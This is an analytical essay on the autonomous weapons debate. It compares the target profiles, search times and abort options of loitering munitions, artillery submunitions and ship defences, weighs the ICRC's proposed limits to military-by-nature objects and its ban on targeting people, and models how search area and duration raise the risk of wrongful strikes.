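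In 2017, SIPRI reported that machine learning for target recognition had not gone beyond experiments, but this is no longer true. The policy institute CEPA now describes a growing number of drones, loitering munitions, air defences and ground vehicles with onboard computer vision. Makers can freeze a neural network before launch so that the target profile doesn't change during the attack, but this doesn't make the profile easier to interpret.

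A camera, unlike a radio receiver, can find a radar that is switched off and show a farmhouse or a person beside the target. But the software would have to be trained to recognise people, and someone would have to decide what the weapon does when it recognises one. SIPRI found no weapon in service that could detect whether civilians surrounded its target. A commander who must approve every possible strike in advance can judge the short list of frequencies more easily than an image classifier, even if a good classifier would make fewer mistakes during the attack.

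### Nine hours over a district

Harpy and its relative Harop can search for far longer than Brimstone. Their maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), advertises that users can launch Harpy without knowing where the target is. Watts and Bode give Harpy an endurance of nine hours and a range of 200 kilometres. Users set the loitering area, but its maximum size is not public.

IAI's *HARPY* (2025) calls the weapon "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget". Harpy does have a kind of abort function. If the radar stops transmitting during the attack, Harpy breaks off and goes back to loitering, which saves the munition for another attempt. The radar crew can protect themselves this way by switching off the radar. A commander who learns that a family has returned to the farmhouse next door can't use this function to stop the attack, because she doesn't control the radar. Watts and Bode mention that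 IAI developed a data link for Harpy to let an operator designate targets remotely, but the current brochure doesn't advertise one.

According to SIPRI, most loitering munitions destroy themselves if they find no target. Users of the newer Harpy NG can have it come down in a designated area or attack a secondary target if it cannot find the preferred one. A secondary target extends the attack to objects that were not the reason for the mission, so the commander has to check the lists of both preferred and secondary targets against the whole area before launch. She may be more inclined to approve a doubtful entry on the secondary list because she doesn't expect the weapon to use it.

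Harop carries a camera and can attack targets that emit no signal. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) lists tanks, air defences, command posts, supply depots and unmanned vessels as targets, and describes a nine-hour search of a designated area, supervised by a person who can abort the attack. SIPRI adds that the operator can abort until a few seconds before impact, then send Harop back to loiter, make it destroy itself or, in some cases, bring it home. IAI also claims that jamming of satellite navigation does not affect Harop. Navigation affects the area limit as well as the flight, because a munition that has lost its position cannot keep within a designated area.

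It is harder to establish whether Harop can also attack without anyone approving the strike. SIPRI reported in 2017 that it had a fully autonomous mode, apparently reserved for attacks on air defences. IAI's current brochure mentions only the camera and the human supervisor. Watts and Bode quote analysts who say Harop homes in on radars by itself, but also company material in which an operator selects the target on a video screen. They warn that public information on such weapons is patchy and sometimes contradictory, and that a munition may have functions its owners have never used. Harop probably works with an operator in normal use, but outsiders cannot rule out a fully autonomous mode.

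### Seconds over a field

BONUS and its German counterpart SMArt 155 are artillery shells, so their limits come mostly from physics. BAE Systems' *Bofors 155mm BONUS munition* gives a range of up to 35 kilometres. The shell's two munitions search up to 32,000 square metres of ground, the area of a circle with a radius of about 100 metres. They rotate as they fall and attack as soon as they locate a target. The intended targets are self-propelled guns, infantry fighting vehicles and tanks.

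The SMArt munition begins its search 150 metres above the ground and covers up to 35,000 square metres, according to its manufacturer, Diehl (2007). It fires the first time it passes over anything it detects as a target. At an assumed falling speed of 15 metres per second, the search would last 10 seconds. The munition destroys itself when its battery runs out.

No user could extend such a search to an hour, whatever the orders said. The 300-square-kilometre box in the air-defence radar example is more than 9,000 times as large as a BONUS footprint. However, placing the footprint correctly depends on how accurate the gunners' information was. A shell that averages 500 metres per second takes 70 seconds to travel 35 kilometres, and vehicles can drive into or out of a 100-metre circle in much less time. The makers do not advertise any way to call off a munition after firing. The number of strikes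 depends on how many shells the gunners fire, so a battery of six guns that each fire two BONUS shells releases 24 munitions.

### A gun that stays switched on

Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, has no fixed time limit on its search, so the crew can leave it active for as long as they think the ship is in danger. Its safety depends on a very restrictive target profile and on a person who watches it.

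The target profile for Phalanx is based on how an object moves. SIPRI explains that the control system checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it would hit the ship if it continued on its predicted path, and how fast it is travelling. Phalanx engages only objects heading for the ship at speeds within a set range, which the crew can adjust. An airliner flying past at a distance fails the second test. A friendly aircraft flying straight towards the ship might pass all three, and guns of this kind rarely have the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft. In automatic mode, the operator supervises and can stop the engagement.

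The search area is the zone around the ship, so it moves with the ship. The same settings may be very safe in mid-ocean and much less so near a busy harbour. Armed forces seem to have taken such differences into account by limiting target types more strictly on land. Centurion, the land-based version of Phalanx, engages only incoming projectiles, whereas Phalanx on a ship can also fire at surface craft such as fast attack boats. SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the higher risk of hitting the wrong thing on land.

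### Drones that follow and drones that search

Ukraine and Russia fielded camera-guided drones in 2025 and 2026, and the term "AI drone" covers weapons that work very differently. In the simpler kind, a pilot flies the drone by video, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. The software then locates the same patch of image in each new frame and steers towards it, so the drone can finish its attack even if jamming cuts the radio link. The software doesn't need to identify what type of object it is tracking. It can switch to the wrong target, for example a neighbouring vehicle when smoke hides the marked one.

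In the ICRC's view, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon merely because it locks onto a target that somebody has already defined. The definition in the December 2025 rolling text leads to the same conclusion, because a drone that follows the pilot's mark carries out only the engagement. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, by Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, adopts that definition for its exercises.

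A drone that searches for its own target could use the same airframe, camera and processor. It would fly to an area, run a classifier on every frame and dive at an object that scored above the threshold. It would need a target library, a boundary, a time limit and an instruction for when it finds nothing, because no pilot would be watching to supply these limits. Some cases fall in between. If the software outlines several vehicles and the pilot approves one, a person still selects the target. But if the drone loses the marked vehicle after the link has gone, and its program allows it to switch to another of the same type, the drone is then selecting a target itself, even though the pilot may never have meant to activate an autonomous weapon.

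A video of the strike would look much the same in all these cases. CEPA cautions that onboard computer vision does not by default make a weapon fully autonomous. It cites an engineer who worked on the Turkish drone Kargu and said privately that it is not programmed to attack without human supervision. A developer's private remark is weak evidence, but the caution is sound. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) likewise reported that many loitering munitions required an operator to approve each strike. Such an approval step can be implemented in software, so an army might remove it with an update that nobody outside would notice.

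The table compares the weapons. "Not public" means that the makers' documents and the surveys named here give no figure.

| Weapon | Target type | Search time | Search area | Strikes | Can a person abort? | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Transmitting radars | Up to 9 hours in the air | Set by the user; maximum not public | One | Not public; breaks off by itself if the radar goes silent | IAI; Watts and Bode |
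| Harop | Air defences, tanks, command posts, depots, unmanned vessels | Up to 9 hours in the air | Set by the user; maximum not public | One | Yes, until seconds before impact | IAI; SIPRI |
| Brimstone, searching by itself | Armoured vehicles | Seconds; exact figure not public | Strip between the start and stop distances; maximum not public | One per missile, up to 12 missiles per jet | No | Mulholland; SIPRI |
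| BONUS | Self-propelled guns, infantry fighting vehicles, tanks | Duration of the fall; figure not public | Up to 32,000 m² | Two per shell | None advertised | BAE Systems |
| SMArt 155 | Armoured vehicles | Duration of the fall from 150 m; figure not public | Up to 35,000 m² | One per submunition | None advertised | Diehl |
| Phalanx | Fast objects on course to hit the ship; also surface craft | As long as the crew leaves it on | Zone around the ship; dimensions not public | Repeated; any cap not public | Yes | SIPRI |
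| Camera-guided drones in Ukraine and Russia | If following: whatever the pilot marks. If searching: library not public | Varies by model | If following: none, as the pilot searches. If searching: not public | One if the drone destroys itself | If following: only while the radio link works. If searching: not public | ICRC, on the distinction |

Among these weapons, the ones with short searches rarely have human supervision. The artillery munitions and Brimstone search for seconds and nobody can recall them, while Phalanx and Harop can search for hours with a person watching. Harpy also has a long search but no advertised way for a person to stop it, so it depends most heavily on its narrow target profile.

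### What armed forces do now

According to the ICRC, armed forces usually restrict these weapons to plainly military targets in places without civilians, and sometimes use barriers to keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and almost all have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. The ICRC takes this as evidence that armed forces already impose limits to comply with the law, though it adds that these limits don't resolve every concern. It treats mines as the main exception, since armed forces have used them with far fewer restrictions.

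SIPRI's older count included 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 could engage targets without an operator's direct involvement, and they were mainly defences for ships, vehicles and ground installations. Another 50 only helped a person decide. SIPRI found just four loitering munitions in service that could find and attack targets on their own, all of them Israeli. Germany, Britain and the United States had each started to develop such weapons and then cancelled them, partly because of cost and technology and partly because autonomous targeting was controversial. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times.

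The claim that operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons may well be true of kinds of weapon, or of those that armed forces keep switched on from day to day, but it is doubtful as a statement about the number of weapons in their stores. The ICRC's own definition includes artillery munitions such as BONUS and SMArt, which nobody supervises once they are falling. They are limited instead to a small area and a few seconds. Diehl alone had produced more than 20,000 SMArt submunitions by 2007.

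The ICRC also sees armed forces and manufacturers moving towards more types of target, more varied surroundings and more offensive weapons, including loitering munitions. The small munition described in IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) may be an example. It has both a radar-homing seeker and a camera, and IAI advertises automatic search and engagement of "stationary and moving targets of all types". IAI's website lists an endurance of at least 80 minutes and offers either operator control or full autonomy. Watts and Bode reported in 2023 that the munition could attack transmitting radars by itself but needed an operator's guidance against anything that did not transmit. The new wording may be only marketing, since "automatic" engagement could still include an operator's approval. If IAI means it literally, users can now also send the munition to attack vehicles that are not transmitting, which it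 selects by camera.

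## Can autonomous weapons be confined to objects that are military by nature?

The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature. The phrase comes from the test for a military objective in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either part of the test is civilian.

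A warship contributes to military action by its nature. The ICRC's examples of objects that contribute in other ways are a hill, because of its location; a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, because of its purpose (what the enemy intends to do with it); and a hotel where troops are staying temporarily, because of its use.

### The bus and the tank

The ICRC's main argument is that a target's status can change between activation and the strike. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. Suppose a commander activates a munition at 06:30 to attack buses that the enemy is using to carry troops. One bus drops off its soldiers at 06:50 and picks up villagers at 07:10. If the munition hits it at 07:20, the bus is no longer a military objective, even though the commander's assessment was correct at 06:30. An enemy tank would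 almost certainly still have been a military objective at 07:20.

The ICRC adds that objects that are military by nature are usually easier to distinguish from civilian ones. A weapon that reacts to the sound and shape of a particular military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that looks for utility trucks because enemy soldiers drive them could easily attack civilians fleeing in similar trucks. The law also requires an attacker in doubt to presume that an object normally put to civilian use is civilian. An object's purpose is especially difficult to judge because it depends on how the enemy plans to use it.

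These are legal arguments. The ICRC claims only that the risk is lower, and it offers no accident figures. The argument about time is convincing almost by definition, because an object's nature changes less than its use. The strength of the argument about recognition depends on the sensor and the object. An army lorry may be as military as a tank but still look like a civilian lorry in an infrared image.

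In August 2026 the ICRC proposed this restriction to the GGE as paragraph 36(b) bis, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people as paragraph 35 bis. ("Bis" marks a paragraph inserted between existing ones.) States seem to have accepted neither proposal.

The proposed ban on targeting people was stronger than the proposed restriction to objects that are military by nature. The ban would apply "in all circumstances" and cover development as well as use. The restriction would have joined the list of control measures, which were probably worded with "should", and it mentions only use, although the ICRC's position paper had asked for a restriction on design too. An army could therefore buy a munition that can recognise pickup trucks and promise to keep that part of its target library switched off.

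### A legal category is not a sensor category

No sensor detects whether an object is military by nature, so engineers have to choose sensor readings to stand in for the legal category. Richard Moyes examines this substitution in *Target profiles* (2020), written for the British organisation Article 36, which promotes public scrutiny of weapons. He calls a target profile "always only an approximation of intent".

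Landmines are his simplest example. An anti-personnel mine may go off under any weight above 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under any weight above 150. The mines are designed for soldiers and military vehicles, but a goat can set off an anti-personnel mine and a tractor can set off an anti-vehicle mine.

The ICRC's restriction brings the target type closer to what a commander may lawfully attack at the time of the strike, but it doesn't by itself bring the target profile closer to the target type. Article 36 describes a weapon whose user intends to attack armoured vehicles, but which homes in on the heat of vehicle engines in general. The user's order would satisfy the restriction, but the weapon would also attack cars.

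How often this happens depends on the traffic as well as the weapon. Suppose an area contains *M* armoured vehicles and *C* civilian ones. The profile accepts a proportion *d* of the armoured vehicles and a proportion *f* of the civilian ones. Among the vehicles that match, the share that are armoured is then about

*dM* / (*dM* + *fC*).

If an area contains 10 armoured vehicles and 90 civilian ones, all with warm engines, a profile that accepts every warm engine matches all 100, and 10% of the matches are armoured. Suppose engineers add shape to the profile, so that it accepts 90% of the armoured vehicles and 5% of the civilian ones. It then matches an average of 9 armoured vehicles and 4.5 civilian ones, so about 67% of the matches are armoured. If the munition is equally likely to meet any matching vehicle first, it still has about one chance in three of hitting a civilian vehicle. With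 no civilian vehicles in the area, even the warm-engine profile would match only armoured ones.

In all of these cases, the order is "armoured vehicles only". A restriction on target types therefore has to apply to whatever would match the target profile in a particular place. Otherwise an army could follow the wording of the restriction while its weapons still struck other vehicles. The ICRC considers the worst cases already covered by existing law. In its view, an attack on troop carriers is indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes.

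Article 36 suggests that if a target profile may capture both civilian and military objects, states could prohibit its use in places where the two are mixed, or require the user to keep civilians out. Users would also have a duty to understand what else fits the profile, which depends on tests with civilian vehicles as well as armoured ones.

Some target profiles match the legal category more closely than others. Sari contrasts the Harpy with the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael that can recognise targets from learned image features. The Harpy confirms a radar by its emission, which is the feature that defines the category. A weapon like the SPICE-250 relies on visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones. Sari points out that classifying mobile rocket launchers as military by nature does not settle whether a particular object is a launcher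 or a lorry. Even a radar's pulses reveal its model but not its owner, which matters if both sides, or a neutral neighbour, bought the same model.

States also disagree about how certain an attacker must be. According to Sari's survey of military manuals, Norway requires that an object be more likely than not a lawful target, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Britain gives an object the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. A munition that is right two times in three when it identifies an armoured vehicle might meet the Norwegian standard but fail the French one, though other rules could still forbid both countries from attacking. Two governments could therefore accept the same restriction to military objectives by nature but set different recognition thresholds for their weapons.

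### Hard cases

An abandoned tank is still military by nature, but Article 52(2) also requires that destroying it offer a definite military advantage. It probably does if the enemy could tow the tank away and repair it. Destroying a burnt-out tank offers no such advantage, so it is no longer a military objective. The two may look much the same on camera. A heat sensor could reject the wreck because its engine is cold, but it might also reject a working tank that is waiting in ambush with its engine off. Hitting a wreck often only wastes a munition, but it could harm villagers who are stripping the wreck for parts.

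A decoy works by matching the weapon's target profile. The legal status of an inflatable tank is debatable because the enemy made it for war and it helps by drawing fire, but destroying it usually gains the attacker little. The greater danger is that whoever places the decoy influences where the munition explodes. A false radar transmitter beside a farmhouse could bring a strike there even if the commander had approved only military radars. Restricting the target type doesn't help, because the enemy will imitate whatever types are still allowed. The ICRC expects users to understand how the weapon reacts to deception before they activate it.

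A dual-use radar might guide airliners and also supply data to an air-defence network. Such a radar can be a military objective only through its use, so the restriction would bar autonomous attacks on it. But the munition's receiver measures the same pulses whether or not the air-defence network is using the data. To comply, officers would have to remove from the munition's library any radar model that civil airports also operate. The munition could then no longer find purely military radars of that model by their signals alone.

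It is unclear whether a pickup truck with a machine gun on the back is military by nature. The ICRC uses repurposed utility trucks as an example of what autonomous weapons should not target. But its list of objects that are military by nature includes enemy weapons and weapon systems, and a truck with a heavy gun bolted to it arguably fits that description. The proposed paragraph contains no definition. If states leave the matter open, one army could exclude all pickups and another could include any pickup that its software classifies as armed. The second army's rule would depend on how well the software can distinguish a gun from a ladder or a length of pipe.

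A military ambulance may use the same hull as an armoured personnel carrier, which the ICRC lists as typically military, but the law gives the ambulance special protection. The two vehicles may have the same shape and engine heat, and mud or darkness can hide the red cross on the ambulance's side.

One possible remedy is to give the weapon a second profile of things it must not attack, so that it holds its fire if it detects an ambulance, for example. Article 36 raises several objections. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and their markings are not always visible. Protection would come to depend on whether people and vehicles carry signs a machine can read, although the law presumes they are civilian when there is doubt. If fighters learned that a red cross stops an attack, they would have a reason to misuse it. Commanders might also accept attacks they would otherwise refuse, because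 they expect the machine to catch mistakes.

Article 36 suggests that commanders assess the attack as if the weapon had no such feature. If they do, the feature seems worth having as an extra check, because it can only prevent strikes. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a commander ignored the feature when she approved the search.

When a tank's crew surrenders, the people inside become protected, but the tank may remain a military objective. Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France are among the states that read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. Whatever the flag means, a tank flying one still matches a target profile based on shape and heat. Neither of the ICRC's proposed paragraphs would prohibit the weapon, because it targets a tank and not a person. Article 36 says explicitly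 that it objects to target profiles of people, not to every weapon that harms people. The proposed ban would therefore protect soldiers on foot from a danger that tank crews would still face.

### Weapons that target people

The ICRC's legal argument for the ban is that a person's status can change in seconds and often depends on intention. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to fire it may produce similar sensor readings. Wounded people may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy for help. Even a correct description of what a civilian is doing may not show whether they are protected. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if the motive is personal gain, but loses protection during the theft if the aim is to help the other side.

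International law forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that a swarm of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury might break this rule, because it could repeatedly strike soldiers who are already out of the fight. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC considers such weapons probably incompatible with that standard.

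Article 36 adds a moral argument. A weapon with a profile for people reduces them to a few measurable characteristics and kills them on that basis, which the organisation considers dehumanising for soldiers as well as civilians. This objection would remain even if software could one day recognise surrender as reliably as a soldier does, although much of the legal case would then weaken.

Developers might instead try to build a profile for enemy combatants only. The practical difficulty is showing that a person is a combatant. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) asks what readings could be enough to overturn the presumption that a person is a civilian, given equipment faults and enemy interference. It also refers to criticism that the categories behind "signature strikes" (attacks on people whose behaviour fits a pattern) reduced the protection of civilian men of "military age".

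Article 36 considers a weaker rule that would allow target profiles of people only where civilians had been effectively kept out of the area. It regards this as a poor substitute because the rule might protect civilians but would still leave wounded and surrendering soldiers at risk of attack.

Artillery also kills soldiers the gunners cannot see, including some who are wounded or about to surrender, and no treaty bans it for that reason. Article 36 would presumably answer that artillery applies force to a place and time that a person has chosen, whereas an autonomous weapon applies it to whatever matches a profile. This does affect who makes the decision, but it may matter little to a wounded soldier under an unobserved bombardment. The arguments about scale and use outside war seem stronger, since a police force has little use for artillery but might well want a cheap drone that finds people.

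The two ICRC proposals work better together than separately. A rifle is a weapon and therefore military by nature, so a drone that attacked rifles could satisfy the restriction on objects while killing whoever carried them. The proposed ban would prohibit such a drone, because it covers any profile that "otherwise represents one or more persons". A profile for motorcycles might escape the ban if its designers insisted that it represented only the machine, but the restriction on objects would exclude it because an ordinary motorcycle is not military by nature.

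States have distinguished between people and objects before, banning anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC also cites the bans on blinding lasers and on the anti-personnel use of exploding bullets, and observes that these rules did not stop armed forces from developing similar technology for use against equipment. It wants states to act before anti-personnel autonomous weapons exist, though it may already be too late. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* cites a UN panel's 2021 report that such weapons or remotely piloted drones had hunted retreating forces in Libya.

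### What the restriction would cost

Article 52(2) does not rank an object's nature above its location, purpose or use. A rule that allowed autonomous attacks only on objects military by nature would therefore go beyond existing law, which is a serious objection for governments that consider existing law sufficient. The ICRC accepts that the rule would add to existing law. According to WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, the ICRC told the GGE that its text should go beyond restating the law by clarifying how it applies and adding measures for the particular problems of these weapons.

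The ICRC also argues that existing law already comes close to the same result. Attackers must keep checking whether an object is still a military objective, so they cannot approve a whole class of buses or hotels in advance. The ICRC considers it difficult, "if not impossible", to ensure that autonomous weapons strike only lawful targets unless those targets are military by nature. The argument is persuasive for vehicles that change use within an hour, but less so for a depot that an army has occupied for months.

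However, the restriction would make little difference to attacks on fixed objects. A commander who wants to destroy a bridge or an occupied hotel usually knows where it is, so she can choose it herself and send a weapon to its coordinates without the weapon having to select anything. The restriction would mainly affect objects that move and become military through use, such as lorries, buses and boats. An autonomous search is most useful against these objects because their location is hard to know in advance, but an earlier judgement about their status is also most likely to be out of date.

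This limit would be a much greater disadvantage against an enemy that has few tanks or warships. Autonomous weapons would have almost nothing to attack if an armed group travelled in pickups and commandeered buses, while the group's own autonomous weapons could lawfully attack its opponent's armoured vehicles. A regular army might also move more of its troops into civilian vehicles to escape attack, which would endanger everyone else who drives the same models.

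The restriction, however, only prevents a machine from selecting such vehicles. An operator can still watch a pickup, decide that it is a military objective and mark it for a drone to follow. If jamming cuts the link before the operator finds the pickup, this is not possible, and the restriction would prevent some lawful attacks. But in those attacks the weapon would have to distinguish a fighter's pickup from a farmer's without help, which no profile based on the vehicle's appearance can do if both are the same model.

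Some governments think that approving a category of targets gives people too little control, even if the category is strictly military. In a United Nations transcript of the GGE's final session, Bangladesh's delegate argued that human control "should not end with defining a category of targets" and should extend to the specific targets. As a general rule, this would rule out using autonomous weapons to search for air-defence radars as well as pickups. The ICRC is more permissive and accepts some uncertainty about which radar the munition will strike, provided that any radar it could strike would be a lawful target.

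Defence against incoming weapons is the hardest case to fit into the restriction. Czechia's delegate warned in the same United Nations transcript against a definition that automatically covered air and missile defences or the systems that protect vehicles from incoming projectiles. These systems have to react within strict time limits. Missiles are military by nature, so the restriction seems to allow defences against them. But a system such as Phalanx recognises a threat by its speed and course, which do not show what the object is. An attacker can also load explosives into a civilian speedboat or onto a commercial drone, and the defender's sensors may not detect them.

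A ship's crew could limit automatic fire to objects that move like missiles and require a person to approve fire at boats and slow drones. That would preserve most of the restriction, though a crew facing dozens of cheap drones at once might not have time to approve each shot. Article 36 has doubts about profiles for protected objects, but it thinks software could manageably make a ship's missile defence stop firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because the surroundings are fairly controlled and protected objects can appear in only a few ways. It adds that the crew should not treat this feature as a reason to leave the system on continuously or to supervise it less. An exception limited to objects on course to hit the defended ship or vehicle would answer most of Czechia's concern. That concern might also suggest excluding defensive systems from the definition altogether,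 but this would be much broader, since it could also remove them from any rules on supervision, time and area.

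## How do the size of the area and the length of the search change the risk?

A munition that mistakes one civilian lorry in twenty for a target will probably make no mistakes if it encounters two lorries, but will almost certainly make at least one if it encounters two hundred. The size of the search area strongly affects how many it encounters. A longer search also raises the risk, because the munition covers more ground and the commander's information gets older.

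In the early 2000s, engineers at the US Air Force's graduate school worked out how the size of the search area affects a "wide area search munition", a small flying weapon that looks for mobile targets such as missile launchers and destroys itself when it attacks. They mainly wanted to know how often the weapon would succeed, but their equations also give the chance that it strikes the wrong object.

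### One munition and one target

*Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) defines a false target as an object that the recognition software could mistake for a real target, for example because it has a similar size and shape. If there is on average one such object, such as a civilian lorry, in each square kilometre, and the munition attacks 5% of those it meets, then the rate of wrongful attacks per square kilometre searched, α, is 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. An attack counts as wrongful if the object is not a real target, whether it is a lorry full of people or a rock.

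The munition has only one warhead, so a wrongful attack also ends the search. Jacques assumes that false targets are scattered at random, independently of each other. If the munition could keep attacking, the number of wrongful attacks over *x* square kilometres would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare independent events, with an average of α*x*. The chance of no wrongful attack is therefore e^(−α*x*).

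Now suppose that one true target lies somewhere in an area *A*, and that every spot is equally likely. The munition searches the area in a single sweep. When it gets to the target it has already searched *x* square kilometres, where *x* could be anything from 0 to *A*, and it is still flying only if it has attacked nothing on the way. Averaging e^(−α*x*) over all values of *x* gives the chance that a munition with perfect recognition of the target reaches it first:

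(1/*A*) ∫₀ᴬ e^(−α*x*) d*x* = (1 − e^(−α*A*)) / (α*A*).

If the area contains no true target, the chance of a wrongful strike is 1 − e^(−α*A*). The table gives both results for two of the rates Jacques uses in his examples. Its areas include the ridge (20 km²) and the whole district (300 km²) from the air-defence radar example, but here there is only one radar.

| Area searched | α = 0.05: strikes the target first | α = 0.05: wrongful strike if there is no target | α = 0.005: strikes the target first | α = 0.005: wrongful strike if there is no target |
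|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 79% | 39% | 98% | 5% |
| 20 km² | 63% | 63% | 95% | 10% |
| 100 km² | 20% | 99% | 79% | 39% |
| 300 km² | 7% | Over 99% | 52% | 78% |

The results depend only on the product α*A*, so a munition with a tenth of the error rate can search ten times the area at the same risk, as the figures for 10 km² and 100 km² show. Better recognition therefore protects civilians only if commanders don't use all of the improvement to search more ground.

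The columns for an empty area may matter more than they seem to. A munition stops searching once it finds its target, but if the target isn't there, it keeps examining false targets until its time or fuel runs out. If the intelligence was wrong and the radar has already left, the commander gains nothing from the attack and the risk of a wrongful strike is highest.

Real munitions also sometimes fail to recognise a target. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) gives the formulas for a munition that recognises the target with probability *p*. The chance of striking the target becomes *p* times the earlier result, and the chance of striking nothing is (1 − *p*)e^(−α*A*). The remaining probability is the chance of a wrongful strike. With *p* = 0.8 and α = 0.05, a search of 10 km² ends in a strike on the target 63% of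 the time, a wrongful strike 25% of the time and no strike 12% of the time. Searching 100 km² raises the chance of a wrongful strike to 84%.

An area with several targets is more forgiving. If true targets are also scattered at random, with β of them per square kilometre, the chance that a munition with perfect recognition strikes one of them is

β/(α + β) × (1 − e^(−(α + β)*A*)).

Four radars in 300 km² make β about 0.013. With α = 0.005, a munition searching the whole district would strike a radar 72% of the time and something else 27% of the time. With α = 0.05, it would strike a radar only 21% of the time. If the commander enlarges the area and the new ground has the same mixture of true and false targets, the proportion of wrongful strikes doesn't change, although a strike of some kind becomes more likely. The proportion rises if the new ground contains lorries but few radars, which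 is likely if she began with the most promising places.

### Where the formula goes wrong

These percentages don't predict what a particular weapon would do. Jacques checked related formulas for pairs of munitions against a simulation, and the results differed by less than 6%. But the simulation shared most of the formulas' assumptions, so while the agreement is evidence that the algebra is right, it doesn't show whether the assumptions hold in a war.

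The error rate is the most doubtful number. Jacques reports that earlier analyses had found that it matters more than any other single factor to whether such munitions succeed, and he stresses that it depends on the place as well as the weapon. A munition looking for Scud missile launchers in a desert will meet far fewer misleading objects than one looking for a command van near a motorway junction. Engineers can fly the sensor over a test range to estimate what share of lorries the software accepts as targets, but somebody still has to estimate how many lorries there will be. If tests give a rate of 0.005 and the real rate is 0.05, the chance of reaching a single target in 100 km² is 20% instead of 79%.

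A simulation that leaves out false targets makes a weapon look much better than it is. *Cooperative Behavior Schemes* (Gillen, 2001) describes an earlier study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that simulated swarms of cheap autonomous munitions. The simulated battlefield contained only clusters of targets, so the munitions could not attack the wrong object.

Civilian vehicles and buildings cluster in villages and along roads. Suppose α averages 0.05 across a region, but half of the possible 10 km² boxes have a rate of 0.1 and the others have a rate of zero. If there is no true target, a munition has a 63% chance of a wrongful strike in a box with the higher rate and no chance in the others. The average, 32%, is lower than the 39% in the table, but it understates the risk to people who live in the higher-rate boxes. A commander with a good map can reduce the risk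 by drawing the boundary to exclude villages. The shape and position of the area can therefore matter as much as its size.

When several munitions see the same object, their mistakes are not independent. In an example by Jacques, a munition has on average a 10% chance of attacking a false target, but some types of false target are more deceptive than others. If one munition has already mistaken an object for a target, the chance that another will do so rises to 14.5%. This makes it less effective to require two munitions to agree before they attack. In his simulations, requiring agreement raised the success rate from 20% to 49% when α was 0.05 and the warhead was powerful. When α was 0.005, it slightly lowered the success rate, from 72% to 70%, because the pair rejected more real targets. These simulations assumed independent errors, so the benefit would probably be smaller in practice.

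Finally, the formulas are for stationary objects and a single sweep. A moving launcher can escape by driving onto ground that the munition has already searched, and a civilian lorry can drive onto ground that it has not yet searched, where the munition may detect it.

### Minutes and square kilometres

The area a munition searches in one sweep equals the width of the strip its sensor sees multiplied by its speed and flight time. Gillen gives a width of about half a mile, or 0.8 kilometres. Schulz (2003), in *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory*, describes a munition under development for the US Army that was to cruise for 45 minutes. If a munition with both features flew at an assumed speed of 360 kilometres per hour, it would search 288 km² an hour and 216 km² in 45 minutes.

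A time limit on this munition also limits how much ground it can search. If the commander allows 20 minutes, it can cover no more than 96 km². A slow drone that flies at 100 kilometres per hour and sees a strip 200 metres wide would cover less than 7 km² in that time, so two armies could obey the same time limit and take very different risks.

A limit on area does not limit time in the same way, because the munition can search the same area again. It would search the 20 km² ridge in just over four minutes and could repeat the search about ten times. These extra passes would probably add less risk than searching new ground. A munition that has correctly rejected a parked lorry will often reject it again from the same side. But recognition depends on the viewing angle, as Jacques notes, so the munition might mistake the lorry for a target from another direction, and other lorries may have arrived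 between passes. With α = 0.05 and no target present, the chance of a wrongful strike on the ridge would be between 63%, as for a single pass, and near certainty, as for 216 km² of new ground.

The relationship is different again for a weapon that detects radar signals, such as Harpy. Its receiver may pick up transmitters over much of the area at once, so it doesn't need to fly over each of them. The risk then depends on which transmitters are within range and how many of them switch on during the search. A time limit therefore helps to limit how many transmitters the weapon detects, as the narrow strip a camera covers limits how many objects it detects.

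If a munition's designers care only about success, the length of the search may even affect how strict its recognition threshold should be. Kish and colleagues calculated the best threshold for each moment of the flight. Early on, a strict threshold makes sense because a wrongful attack wastes the chance to find the real target later. Near the end, little of that chance remains, so the best strategy is to accept almost anything that might be a target. They call this "go for broke". A munition designed this way would be most dangerous to bystanders in its last few minutes, and a shorter time limit would make those minutes come earlier without removing the danger.

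An army would lose little by fixing the threshold before launch instead of varying it during the search. When Kish and colleagues also capped the chance of a wrongful attack, the best threshold became closer to constant. In their two examples where true and false targets were mixed evenly, varying the threshold improved the chance of hitting a target by less than 4% compared with the best fixed setting.

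### How information ages

The commander's information about the target is often out of date by the time the search begins. If a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres per hour, after 10 minutes it could be up to 6.7 kilometres from its last known position, anywhere in a circle of 140 km². After half an hour, the circle has a radius of 20 kilometres and covers more than 1,250 km². Roads and terrain will rule out much of this, but the possible area still grows roughly with the square of the delay. Sending the munition sooner may therefore reduce the risk more than improving its sensor.

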